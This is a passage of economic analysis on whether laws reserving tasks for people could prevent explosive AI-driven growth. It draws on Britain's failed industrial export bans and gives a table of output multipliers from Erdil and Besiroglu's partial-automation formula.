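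From the 1780s Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting certain machines, but the bans failed. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints, workers left anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. The bans were meant to stop other countries from catching up, not to slow industrialization at home, so their failure is weak evidence of what happens when a government restricts its own industry. Modern export controls may also work better, because no engineer could reproduce an advanced chip factory from memory the way a skilled mechanic could rebuild a spinning machine.

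Rivalry also puts more pressure on some rules than on others. A government that limited military AI or AI research might fear losing a war, but one that required a human doctor to sign every prescription would mainly lose some efficiency. Such prescription rules and others like them could last for decades without any international agreement. Together they might matter a great deal, because the tasks that the law reserved for people would become weak links.

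Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for partial automation suggests how large this effect could be. It assumes that machines do the automated tasks almost for free and that all displaced workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks. The table shows how many times larger output eventually becomes for two values of the elasticity of substitution, σ.

| Share of tasks reserved for people | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
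|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 5.6 times | 11 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times |

Protecting a few professions would therefore still allow output to expand enormously. Even if the law reserved half of all tasks for people, output could grow by 30 percent a year for about four or five years before it reached the new limit. Spread over thirty years, the same gain would add only about 3 to 5 percentage points to yearly growth. To prevent explosive growth without stopping AI research, governments would need either to reserve a very large part of the economy for people or to make companies introduce AI slowly.
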